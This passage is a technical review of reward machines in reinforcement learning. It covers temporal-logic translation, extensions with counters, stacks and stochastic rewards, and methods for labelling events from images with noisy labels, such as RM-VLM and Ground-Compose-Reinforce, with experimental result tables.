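In this logic, the three-object task is "eventually red, and eventually green, and eventually blue". *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) showed how to translate such formulas, and specifications in several other formal languages, into reward machines automatically. The designer can then write one line instead of a table of transitions, and the agent can still use the learning methods that depend on the machine's structure.

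One standard way to turn a formula into a machine is to rewrite the formula after each label so that it states only what still has to happen. After the label "red", the formula for the three objects becomes "eventually green, and eventually blue". After "green", it becomes "eventually blue", and after "blue" it becomes "true". Each distinct formula becomes a machine state. There are eight, one for each set of objects still to visit, so this produces the same any-order machine as before. A transition to "true" gives a reward of 1.

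The same procedure handles failure. If the agent breaks a decoration before getting coffee, "no decoration until coffee" becomes false, so "false" is a terminal state with no reward.

Translating a temporal logic formula into a reward machine works when a finite number of steps can settle whether the formula is true. The formula "always eventually A" does not meet this condition, because it requires the agent to keep returning to A forever. However often the agent has visited A, the remaining formula is still "always eventually A", so the machine would have a single state and never give a reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that reward machines have the same expressive power as regular expressions and cannot express specifications over infinite sequences, as temporal logic can.

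But temporal logic cannot express every task that a reward machine can. For example, a machine with two states can track whether the agent has visited red an even number of times, which no temporal logic formula can express.

### Objectives that never end

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where rewarding each completed round leads to the wrong behaviour when the task is to patrol forever. A robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in the corners of an office, but a loose electrical wire blocks the direct route from A to B. The robot can go from A through D and C to B and return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire, which has a one in five chance of disabling it permanently.

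Suppose that each trip between neighbouring rooms takes one step and the repair takes no time. A round takes six steps by the safe route and four after a repair. With a reward of 1 at the end of each round and a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route has a return of about 1.26. The repair has an expected return of about 1.70, which accounts for the one in five chance of getting nothing. Discounting less does not solve the problem, because in the long run the safe route averages 0.17 rounds per step and the repair averages 0.2.

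Hahn and colleagues' machines add a condition about infinite runs. The designer marks certain transitions as accepting, such as those that complete a round. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and only then maximise its discounted reward. The safe route meets the condition with probability 1 and the repair with probability 0.8, so the agent prefers the safe route. In their experiment, Q-learning found a patrol that avoided the wire. An omega-regular language is the infinite-sequence counterpart of a regular language.

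The combination can also express preferences. A robot may have to deliver both mail and coffee, but it should preferably collect the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. The designer can express the delivery requirement as the infinite-run condition and the preferred order as a reward.

The drawback is that the condition has absolute priority over reward. If one policy meets it with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.998, the agent must choose the first, however much reward it gives up. These machines can also allow several next states for the same label, which gives the agent more to learn because it has to choose among them.

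### Adding unlimited memory

To solve the parcel problem for any number of parcels, a machine needs memory that can grow. The simplest kind is a counter. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) added counters that the machine can increase, decrease and test for zero. The parcel problem needs only one counter, which goes up with each collection and down with each delivery. The robot gets its reward when the counter returns to zero.

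In one of their tasks, set in the office grid, the agent must collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each item, and deliver everything. It fails if it makes or delivers the wrong number of coffees. The counting automaton needs three non-terminal states and two counters. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counts, so its size grows with the maximum amount of mail.

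In theory, two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Counters shorten the machine's description, but they don't reduce the number of situations the agent must learn to handle, because its policy depends on the counter values as well as the machine state. If each of two counters can take 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations for each machine state. Bester and colleagues also adapted counterfactual experiences to these machines, and they suggest limiting the extra updates to counter values that have already occurred.

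*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* uses a stack instead, a list where the machine can add, read or remove items only at the top. The machine can recognise all deterministic context-free languages, which include all regular languages and many nested patterns. For example, a robot might open a series of red and blue doors and then have to close them in reverse order. The machine adds a door's colour to the stack when the robot opens it, and removes the top colour when the robot closes a door of that colour.

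A single stack can check that two counts match, as in the parcel task, but not that three do, so it cannot express the mail-and-coffee task. With two colours, the number of possible stacks also doubles with each open door, reaching 2²⁰, or about a million, at 20 doors.

Counters have a different weakness, because the machine can test only whether they are zero. Suppose an agent should go to C if it has visited A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, point out that both ordinary reward machines and counting automata need a number of branches that grows with M. They built machines on a language designed to check how software behaves while it runs. The language can store numbers in variables and compare them directly, so one "if" statement is enough for any M.

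They tested this on a grid where the agent reads a number N between 1 and 10 at A, and then has to visit B, C, and finally D, N times. Their agent learned the task for all ten values. Agents with counting automata failed when N was above 3 because the researchers had defined the number-reading events only up to 3. With more events, the automata could have handled larger values, but this would have meant more work for the designer. For values up to 3, the counting automaton with counterfactual experiences learned fastest.

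The machines can have infinitely many states, so Q-learning with a table loses its convergence guarantee. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by limiting N in their experiments. A table also treats each stored number separately, so learning the task for 10 visits does not teach the agent to do it for 11. Exactly which tasks these machines can express is still unknown.

### Changing the rewards or the inputs

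Two other extensions keep the memory finite. In Corazza, Gavran and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), each transition gives a random reward drawn from a fixed distribution. Their example is an agent that finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and sells it at a market where prices vary. An ordinary simple reward machine can give only a fixed reward for each sale.

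This makes the description of the rewards more accurate but does not change which behaviour is best. Corazza and colleagues proved that two such machines have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards match after every label sequence. A designer who knows the average price could therefore use an ordinary machine. The extension is more useful when an algorithm has to infer the machine from noisy rewards. Their algorithm requires a bound on the noise in advance and assumes that the noise does not completely hide the difference between two average rewards.

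An ordinary simple reward machine cannot give a reward for reaching a cell that no proposition marks, although a Markovian reward could. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have no labelling function. Instead, each transition has a condition on the environment state itself, such as "x is at least 3 and y is less than 5".

The conditions must belong to a logic in which an algorithm can always determine whether a formula can be true, and each possible input must match exactly one transition. The machine still has finitely many states, so it cannot count parcels without limit unless the environment state includes the count. The approach suits environments whose state consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as coordinates. If the agent receives a camera image instead, the condition "the agent is on a red object" would have to be a formula about thousands of pixels.

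## How can the machine's events be recognised in images?

With a reward machine, the labelling function determines which propositions currently hold, and the machine stores what matters about the past. When the agent in the three-object grid steps up onto blue, the labelling function only has to detect that the agent is on a blue object. The machine state then determines whether the step earns a reward.

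The labelling function can recognise events in images only if the propositions describe things that images can show, such as "the agent is on a red object" but not "the agent has visited red". For some events, it needs two images. For example, if a box vanishes when the agent picks it up, the function has to compare the images from just before and just after the pickup.

### Why labelling is easy in a simulator

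In a simulator, a labelling function can be one line of code. The program that draws the grid already stores the agent's coordinates, so the label is "blue" whenever they are (7, 7). A camera supplies only pixels. A 336 × 336 colour image consists of 338,688 numbers, none of which is the agent's position. These numbers also change with the lighting and the viewpoint, although the label should stay the same.

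Most research has avoided this difficulty. Li and colleagues observe that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on hand-designed labelling functions with access to the simulator. Krug and Neider add that someone has to write a suitable function for each environment and task. Without one, the agent cannot use the machine. Li and colleagues compare this to a boss who tells an employee to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". The employee understands the sequence of steps but doesn't know what to look for.

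There are several ways to get the labels, and they differ mainly in what somebody has to supply.

| Source of labels | What somebody must supply | What labels each step when the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written detectors | Code for every feature, and often extra sensors | The code |
| Learning from rewards | The machine and the true rewards during training | A trained network |
| Learning from labelled episodes | Correct labels for hundreds or thousands of episodes | A trained network |
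| Code from a foundation model | A list of the simulator's variables | The code |
| Answers from a vision-language model | A question and two example images for each proposition, and a few labelled episodes | A small network trained on the answers |

### Hand-written detectors

In *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) used hard-coded detectors with a simulated robot arm. The arm's policy received a colour image of the table from above and chose where to pick something up or put it down. In one task, the robot had to put three coloured blocks in their places in a container. Fifteen yes-or-no features determined the machine state, recording, for example, whether a block was on the table, in the gripper or in a certain part of the container. The researchers considered it feasible to program such detectors for a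 robot with a depth camera, which measures how far away each point is.

A simpler task was to stack one red block on another. Standard deep Q-learning did not find a good policy, because the network did not learn when to pick up and when to place. The same type of network easily learned to sort images into the machine's states when the researchers trained it to do only that. Choosing an action was also easy once the state was known, but learning both tasks at once from rewards was much harder.

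With shaped rewards alone, the agent reached an acceptable success rate after 1,500 training batches. When it also received the machine state, it needed only 200. The state of the machines in these tests depended only on what the detectors found in the current scene, so the improvement came from labels and rewards, not from memory.

Hand-written detectors are practical for a few blocks of known colours on a bare table. A new kind of object may require new code.

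### Learning the labels from rewards

An agent may know the structure of its task without being able to recognise the objects in it. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) gave agents a machine and the rewards for each episode, but no labelling function. Their example is a grid where the agent must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. The agent receives 64 × 64 images and has to learn which ones show it standing on the pickaxe.

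A network assigns each image a probability for every possible label. The machine's transitions turn these into probabilities for its next state, and the states predict the reward. Because every step is differentiable, backpropagation can use errors in the predicted reward to correct the network's labels.

Suppose the machine for the three-object grid is certainly in "None", and the network gives the next image a 0.7 probability of "red", 0.2 of "green" and 0.1 of no object. The machine is then in "Red" with probability 0.7, "Green" with probability 0.2 and "None" with probability 0.1. If the true reward shows that the agent has just reached its first object, the network gave that outcome a combined probability of 0.9, and training pushes it closer to 1. The reward does not show which object it was, but later steps give more evidence about the labels. If a second visit to the same cell brings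 no progress but a visit to another cell does, the two cells must have different labels.

This example assumes a different reward for each stage of the task. With a reward only at the end, failed episodes provide no feedback, and a successful one indicates only that the last image showed one of the three objects. Umili and colleagues therefore used shaped rewards that depend on how far the machine is from its final state.

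A network can predict every reward correctly and still mislabel the colours. In the any-order task, it could label red "green" and green "red", because all six ways of assigning three names to three colours predict the same rewards. Such a mistake is called a reasoning shortcut. It does no harm in this task, but an agent that reused the labels for "red, then green" would visit the objects in the wrong order. A task with a fixed order allows only one assignment.

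Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find the shortcuts that no amount of data could remove. Five symbols can be relabelled in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways. On average, about 27 of these were consistent with every possible episode in the simpler tasks, and six in tasks that also included cells to avoid.

In training, their agents earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks and nearly as much as agents with the true labelling function. The gap between their agents and those with the true labelling function was smaller when the agent received its coordinates instead of an image.

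Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained one agent on many tasks at once. Rewards were 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, but the variety of tasks made up for the lack of intermediate rewards. One likely reason is that a mix-up of events that fits the rewards of one task contradicts those of another. The agent did almost as well as one given the true labels, including on new tasks, in a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation environment.

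Both methods need correct rewards during training. In a simulator, those rewards usually come from a program that already has the labels. On a physical robot, a person or another system would have to judge the episodes.

### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs no external rewards, but it needs labelled episodes in advance. First, a network learns from those episodes to predict each proposition. A designer then writes a reward machine with the same propositions. Finally, the agent practises in the environment while the network and the machine compute its rewards and the machine's state. Since the network learns propositions instead of whole tasks, it can be reused with any machine built from them.

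Li and colleagues tested this in GeoGrid and in DrawerWorld, a simulated robot environment with two drawers and three boxes. They describe GeoGrid, but not DrawerWorld, as image-based. The GeoGrid data consisted of 5,000 episodes of random moves. For DrawerWorld, they operated the robot by hand for 350 episodes of general activity, such as opening drawers and lifting boxes. A hand-written labelling function then labelled all the data. The experiments therefore show how useful a limited set of correct labels can be, but not how to get those labels without a simulator. Li and colleagues suggest human annotators as one option.

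The robot's random arm movements almost never lift a box, so with labels alone the agent would practise for a very long time without any label changing. Li and colleagues therefore train two value functions for each proposition. One estimates how close the agent is to making the proposition true, and the other how close it is to making it false. GeoGrid has five propositions, so it needs ten functions.

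Combining these functions gives an estimate of progress toward any condition on a machine's edges. For "red or triangle", the estimate is the higher of the two values, and for "red and triangle" it is the lower. Five propositions allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically different conditions, so a separate function for each would be impractical. The estimate for an edge also depends on the edge's reward and the value of the machine state it leads to. The edge with the highest estimate determines the potential used in reward shaping.

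Taking the lower value can greatly overestimate the true value. Suppose the agent needs a red triangle that is ten steps away, but a red circle and a blue triangle are each one step from the agent. With γ = 0.9, the values for "red" and "triangle" are both 1, so the combined estimate is also 1, while the true value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Because the extra rewards are potential-based, such errors do not change which policy is best, but they can mislead the agent while it learns.

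The table gives total rewards according to the true labels, averaged over five training runs. The three baselines all had recurrent memory, and either imitated the data or learned to predict rewards for whole tasks. Two of them were trained with advance knowledge of the tasks.

| Task | Best episode in the data | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Same, without shaping | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
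| GeoGrid: three triangles in a fixed order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeated | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, partly ordered | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| GeoGrid: three colours in order, no triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Robot: hold the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot: lift red, then blue, then green | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot: uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

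Lifting all three boxes is the clearest test of generalisation. No episode in the data involved more than one box, so none earned any reward for this task. The agent still learned to do it, because it could recognise each lift separately and the machine supplied the order. The baselines had no examples of the whole task to learn from.

In GeoGrid, the agent did nearly as well with simpler shaping that depended only on the machine state. On the robot, the simpler shaping scored 0 on all three tasks. The agent never lifted a box, so it never received the reward for lifting one, whereas the value functions also rewarded it for getting closer.

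### ARM-FM's labelling code

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to write the labelling function as Python code. For most tasks, this model was GPT-4o. In one grid task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The function for "has key" checks whether the agent is carrying a key, and the function for "door open" searches every cell of the grid for an open door.

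This code reads the simulator's variables, not pixels. The prompt lists the variables that the code may use, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. The foundation model saves the designer some programming, but the code would not work on a robot that has only a camera. Creus Castanver and colleagues note that their framework would also accept other kinds of yes-or-no tests, including questions put to another model.

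The code is easy to inspect, so a person can spot when it is too specific. For example, one function decides whether the agent has entered the goal room by checking whether it is in the leftmost five columns, which is correct only in layouts where the goal room is on the left. A person reading the code can notice this immediately, but the same shortcut would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

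Agents with the generated machines and code learned three difficult grid tasks almost perfectly, while the baselines made no progress. Creus Castanver and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent directly from images. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how closely the current image matched a description of the completed task. The agent learned nothing in any task tested. The researchers suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and at interpreting such abstract pictures. The descriptions also covered several past events at once, such as picking up a key and opening a door.

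### RM-VLM: one question per proposition

In RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon put simpler questions to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model does not have to judge the whole task. It only has to determine, for example, whether the agent is on a red object in each image. The method has five steps:

1. A language model turns the task description into propositions and a reward machine.
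2. The vision-language model labels a collection of recorded episodes, one proposition at a time. Each prompt contains a description of the scene and two example images, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false.
3. A program uses the labels to calculate a belief over machine states at each step, which makes occasional label errors less harmful. The reward is the change in the expected total that the machine has paid so far. If there is no doubt about the machine state, this is the machine's ordinary reward.
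4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recorded data without further practice, trains a policy. The policy receives the image and the belief.
5. A small network, trained on the vision-language model's answers, labels the images when the policy runs.

Steps 2 and 5 keep the large model out of the control loop, because querying it at every step would take too much compute. A new task with the same propositions can reuse the labelled episodes and needs only a new machine and newly computed rewards. Labelling took about 30 GPU-hours in the simplest domain and 125 in the most compute-intensive one. Training one policy took 2.5 to 8.5 GPU-hours.

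Parac and Ardon tested the method in three domains with Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights.

| Domain | What the images show | Propositions | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | A grid from above | On red, on green, on blue, on a circle, on a triangle | 46,890 |
| OGBench-Scene | A robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube | Drawer unlocked, window unlocked, drawer open, window open, cube in drawer | 1,000,000 |
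| MiniWorld-Pickup | A room in first-person view, with three boxes and three balls | Just picked up something red, something green, something blue, a box, a ball | 728,355 |

The vision-language model labelled every image in GeoGrid and every tenth image in the robot scene, where a program filled in the labels between them. The propositions in MiniWorld-Pickup are momentary events, so for each of the six objects, the model received a complete episode and had to find the frame where the object disappeared. A program then matched the answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames. The model compares images over time here, but only to detect one event, while the reward machine still tracks progress through the task.

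### RM-VLM's results

Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with three methods that have no reward machine. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded episodes. Generative Value Learning, the method that estimates progress from shuffled frames, uses its estimates as rewards. In success detection, the vision-language model judges when the whole task is complete. All three had recurrent memory in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, where the images do not show progress. In the robot scene, they used the last three frames.

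The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs. For the repeated task, the score is the number of rounds completed relative to the number completed by an agent trained with perfect labels.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Progress estimates | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in a fixed order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Grid: the same, repeated | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
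| Grid: all six objects, partly ordered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Grid: three colours in order, no triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open the drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Robot: the same, and open the window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
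| First person: three boxes in a fixed order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| First person: all six objects, partly ordered | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| First person: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| First person: a ball, a box, another ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM did best on all 12 tasks, often by a wide margin, but Parac and Ardon trained these policies with propositions and machines written by experts instead of using the method's first step, in which a language model writes them. They tested the language model's versions separately. The experts also supplied assumptions about which labels are likely in each machine state.

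The recorded episodes also contained a lot of useful behaviour. In GeoGrid, the program that collected them followed one of the four task machines in each episode and moved toward the next useful object 70% of the time, compared with 90% in MiniWorld-Pickup. Such episodes are much more helpful than the random moves in Li and colleagues' GeoGrid data. Parac and Ardon also tested versions of each policy in the environment and chose the best one before measuring its success on 200 new episodes.

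Memory cannot explain all of RM-VLM's advantage. A single image can show whether the robot has put the cube in the drawer, yet RM-VLM scored 0.87 on that task and the best baseline scored 0.06. RM-VLM also had narrower questions and rewards based on the machine. Its machines for the robot scene included necessary steps that the instructions left out, such as unlocking the drawer. The comparison does not separate these effects. The test with yellow paint isolates the effect of memory, but only on progress estimates.

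The learning algorithm also made a large difference. Parac and Ardon repeated the robot tasks with a second offline algorithm, and RM-VLM again beat every baseline. Its success rate at closing and locking rose from 0.53 to 0.92, but its scores on the two cube tasks fell to 0.61 and 0.47. Adding estimates of progress toward each proposition had little effect on final success with either algorithm.

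In a further experiment in GeoGrid, agents learned by practising in the environment, with a small labelling network trained on either the vision-language model's answers or the true labels. Both groups reached the same final performance on all four tasks. For images this simple, the vision-language model could replace the correct labels that Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs.

RM-VLM still needs some correct labels, because the belief calculation uses the model's error rate for each proposition. Parac and Ardon estimated these rates from a small set of labelled episodes. They report that the method works best when an image shows clearly whether a proposition is true. A window can be partly open, for example, so the question for "window open" had to specify that only a fully open window counts and describe where its handle should be.

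## What happens when the labels are wrong?

A wrong label can make later rewards wrong because it changes the reward machine's state. Suppose an agent in the three-object grid is on an empty cell and the labelling function outputs "green". The machine moves from "None" to "Green", and no transition leads back. If the agent then visits red and blue, the machine gives a reward of 1 for an incomplete tour. With a Markovian reward for standing on green, the same mistake would produce only one wrong reward.

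A missed event is often easier to repair. If the agent steps onto red and the label is empty, the machine stays in "None", and the agent can step off and back on, which takes two moves. This doesn't work if the event can happen only once, such as picking up a box that then vanishes. False labels can also trigger a safety constraint. In the GeoGrid task that forbids triangles, a single false "triangle" ends the episode with a reward of −1.

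Small error rates add up over an episode. If each step has a 1% chance of a false label that changes the machine's state, an 11-move tour has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a 100-step episode has a 63% chance. Parac and Ardon measured the effect in GeoGrid by flipping each correct label with a fixed probability. When they flipped 2% of the labels, the machine state became wrong in 46% of episodes of the task with all six objects, and in 37% of episodes of the task that forbids triangles. With 5% flipped, the figures were 75% and 64%.

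### The gold-mining problem

In their 2024 study of noisy labels, Li and colleagues used the example of a mining robot that has to dig up at least one piece of gold and deliver it to a depot. Four cells on the far side of the grid contain gold. Two cells closer to the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The reward machine moves from "No gold" to "Has gold" when the robot digs up gold, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the depot.

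The robot knows its position but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell, which is 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells and 0.3 for the other. So after digging, it doesn't know which state the reward machine is in.

Li and colleagues proved that when the labels can be wrong, the task is a partially observable problem over pairs of an environment state s and a machine state u. The agent's observation depends only on s, so the agent has to infer u from the history.

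They also proved that the choice of detector (the model that estimates the labels) does not affect which behaviour is best, because the detector computes its output from the history, which the agent already has. A better detector can still make a good policy easier to learn.

Access to the true labels can make a better policy possible, but only if the agent cannot observe the environment's full state. In Li and colleagues' example, the environment stays in one of two identical-looking states for the whole episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the state. Without labels, the agent can only guess, and it averages 0.5 per step. If a proposition is true in just one of the states, the agent can use the label to identify the state after the first step and earn 1 on every later step.

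Nothing in the mine is hidden in this way, because the gold is always in the same place. A robot that remembered where it had dug could in principle learn from the rewards which cells were worth visiting. Learning this efficiently is difficult, but a good estimate of the machine state makes it easier.

### Three ways to track the machine state

The simplest tracker, which Li and colleagues call naive, treats every label as correct. In the mine, it labels a dig "gold" if the cell's probability of gold is at least 0.5. This rule mislabels only the pyrite cell with a probability of 0.6. One dig there moves the estimated machine state to "Has gold" for the rest of the episode, and the tracker keeps no record that the label was doubtful.

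Independent belief updating instead keeps a belief over machine states. At each step, it considers every combination of an old machine state u and a possible label σ, and adds the combination's probability to the state that follows:

new belief(u′) = Σ old belief(u) × probability of σ, over all u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

Suppose the robot digs in the pyrite cell, to which it assigns a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Its belief in "Has gold" rises from 0 to 0.3, which is reasonable given the robot's information. If it digs there again, the formula adds 30% of the remaining 0.7, raising the belief to 0.51. After k digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

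| Digs in the same cell | Independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The formula treats each dig as an independent chance of finding gold, but a cell that contains pyrite will contain it every time. Five digs in the same cell therefore give the robot no more evidence than one. Digging in a different cell would add evidence. If the contents of the two pyrite cells were independent, one dig in each would justify a belief of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 that at least one contained gold.

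Independent updating also cannot undo a mistake. Suppose a proposition is either true or false for the whole episode, with equal probability, and the machine advances if it is true. The first image is uninformative, so half of the belief moves to the next machine state. The second image shows that the proposition is false, which means the machine never advanced. Even with the best possible detector, the misplaced half of the belief stays where it is, because the machine has no transition back.

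The third tracker, temporal dependency modelling, avoids both problems by predicting the machine state directly from the history. In the mine, it was enough to update the belief only on the first dig in a cell. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network on episodes labelled with the true machine states. An ideal model of this type gives the correct belief in any environment, whereas the other two trackers are guaranteed to do so only when the agent sees the full state.

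The network predicts the states of only one machine, so for a new task, someone has to label the data with the new machine's states and train another network. The other trackers can reuse the same detector. A very rare transition may also have too few examples for the network to learn it.

### How the agents behaved

Li and colleagues tested the trackers in the mine, the traffic-light environment and a kitchen. In the kitchen task, a cleaning agent starts in the foyer and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 probability of already being done, but the agent cannot see which are done until it enters the kitchen.

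In each of the last two environments, the detectors were first trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour (about 103,000 steps for the traffic light and 397,000 for the kitchen), then on the agents' own episodes. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

| Tracker | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Goes in and does the chores |
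| Independent updating | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
| Prediction from history | Digs in several different cells | Waits for green | Goes in and does the chores |

When the agent reverses through the junction, it cannot see the light. The chance of red is usually below 50%, so the naive tracker records no violation and ignores the remaining risk. Independent updating keeps that risk in the belief, and the agent learns to face the light and wait.

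In the kitchen environment, independent updating gives each chore a new 1/3 chance of being done at every step. After ten steps in the foyer, the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The belief that all three are done is about 95%, while the true probability is 1/27, or about 4%. The naive tracker is also wrong at first, since it treats every chore as undone, but that error leads the agent into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

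The agents received the true rewards during training, so the mining robot earned nothing extra for a higher belief. But it estimated future reward by averaging over machine states, weighted by its belief. Another dig in the same cell could therefore raise the estimate, which probably explains why the robot kept digging.

In a fourth environment, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three trackers led to effective policies, although only prediction from history was accurate on random episodes. The main uncertainty was whether the car had come close enough to the pillar for a touch to count, and a trained car could remove that uncertainty by driving closer.

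### RM-VLM's belief update

RM-VLM adds two kinds of information to the belief calculation: how often the detector makes each type of error, and which true labels are likely in each machine state. For every old machine state and possible true label, it multiplies three numbers:

- the belief in the old machine state
- the probability of that true label in that state
- the probability that the detector would give the output it gave if that label were true

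It adds up the products that lead to each new machine state, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

Parac and Ardon illustrate this with the task "reach red" in GeoGrid. Of the 64 cells, 58 are empty, and each of the other six contains an object with both a colour and a shape. The detector recognises a true proposition 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. Suppose it outputs "red" but no shape. There are two main explanations:

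- The cell is empty and "red" is a false positive: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
- The agent is on a red object and the detector missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002.

After rescaling, the belief that the agent has reached red is only 0.06. If the detector outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief is 0.84. A naive tracker would treat the task as complete in both cases.

This calculation can also correct earlier mistakes. If the belief has wrongly moved to a state where the drawer is unlocked, later labels showing the drawer locked fit that state badly, so the rescaling moves the belief back.

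But it still treats errors on successive images as independent. Suppose reaching red is the first step of a longer task, and the detector always outputs "red" alone for one empty cell. If the likely labels are the same before and after reaching red, an agent that stands on that cell for ten steps will assign a probability of about 47% to having reached red. This is the same problem as in the mine, but it develops more slowly.

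### Label accuracy and task success

The vision-language model's labels were 99.6% correct in GeoGrid. In the first-person environment, it found 97% of the pickup events, and 99% of the events it reported were real. Its accuracy in the robot scene varied much more.

| Proposition | Share of frames where it is true | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
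| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |

The window labels were less accurate than always answering "not open", which would have been correct 63.9% of the time. The small network that labels images while the policy runs learned from the same model's labels. In GeoGrid it was almost 100% accurate, better than that model, but for the open window it reached only 58.3%. Training on many examples can average out occasional labeling mistakes, but not systematic ones.

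Parac and Ardon compared their belief update with two other trackers (the naive tracker and independent updating) and with an agent that had perfect labels. In GeoGrid and the first-person environment, the three trackers scored within 0.03 of one another on every task. The table gives success rates in the robot scene, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief | Perfect labels |
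|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| The same, and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating kept probabilities but did no better than trusting every label. RM-VLM did better because it had extra information about errors and likely labels, and because it used a more detailed machine. Its machine included steps such as unlocking the drawer, so a false "drawer open" label could not complete the task while the drawer was still locked. The other two trackers used machines without these steps, so the comparison does not show how much of RM-VLM's advantage came from the belief calculation alone.

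With this help, the agent could open the window as reliably as with perfect labels, even though the labels for "window fully open" were poor. Closing and locking was harder because it was the only task that required the detector to recognise a closed drawer and window. Wrong labels only partly explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.53. How the agent learns also matters, because the second offline algorithm reached 0.92 with the same labels.

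### Flipping labels in GeoGrid

In a more controlled test, Parac and Ardon trained agents on the randomly flipped GeoGrid labels, then ran the policies with labels flipped at the same rate. They judged success by the true machine state.

| Task | Labels flipped | Naive | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six objects, partly ordered | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
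| | 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Three colours in order, no triangles | 0% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | 2% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| | 5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With a 2% error rate on each of GeoGrid's five propositions, nearly 10% of steps have at least one wrong label. On the six-object task, independent updating spread the belief over so many machine states that the agent never succeeded. On the task with a safety constraint, independent updating did better than the naive tracker at the two higher error rates.

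RM-VLM's calculation needs an estimate of the detector's error rate, and Parac and Ardon tested what happens if the estimate is wrong. On the six-object task, assuming half the true rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate made little difference when 2% of labels were flipped. When 5% were flipped, it reduced success from 0.52 to 0 because the belief became too uncertain for the agent to learn from.

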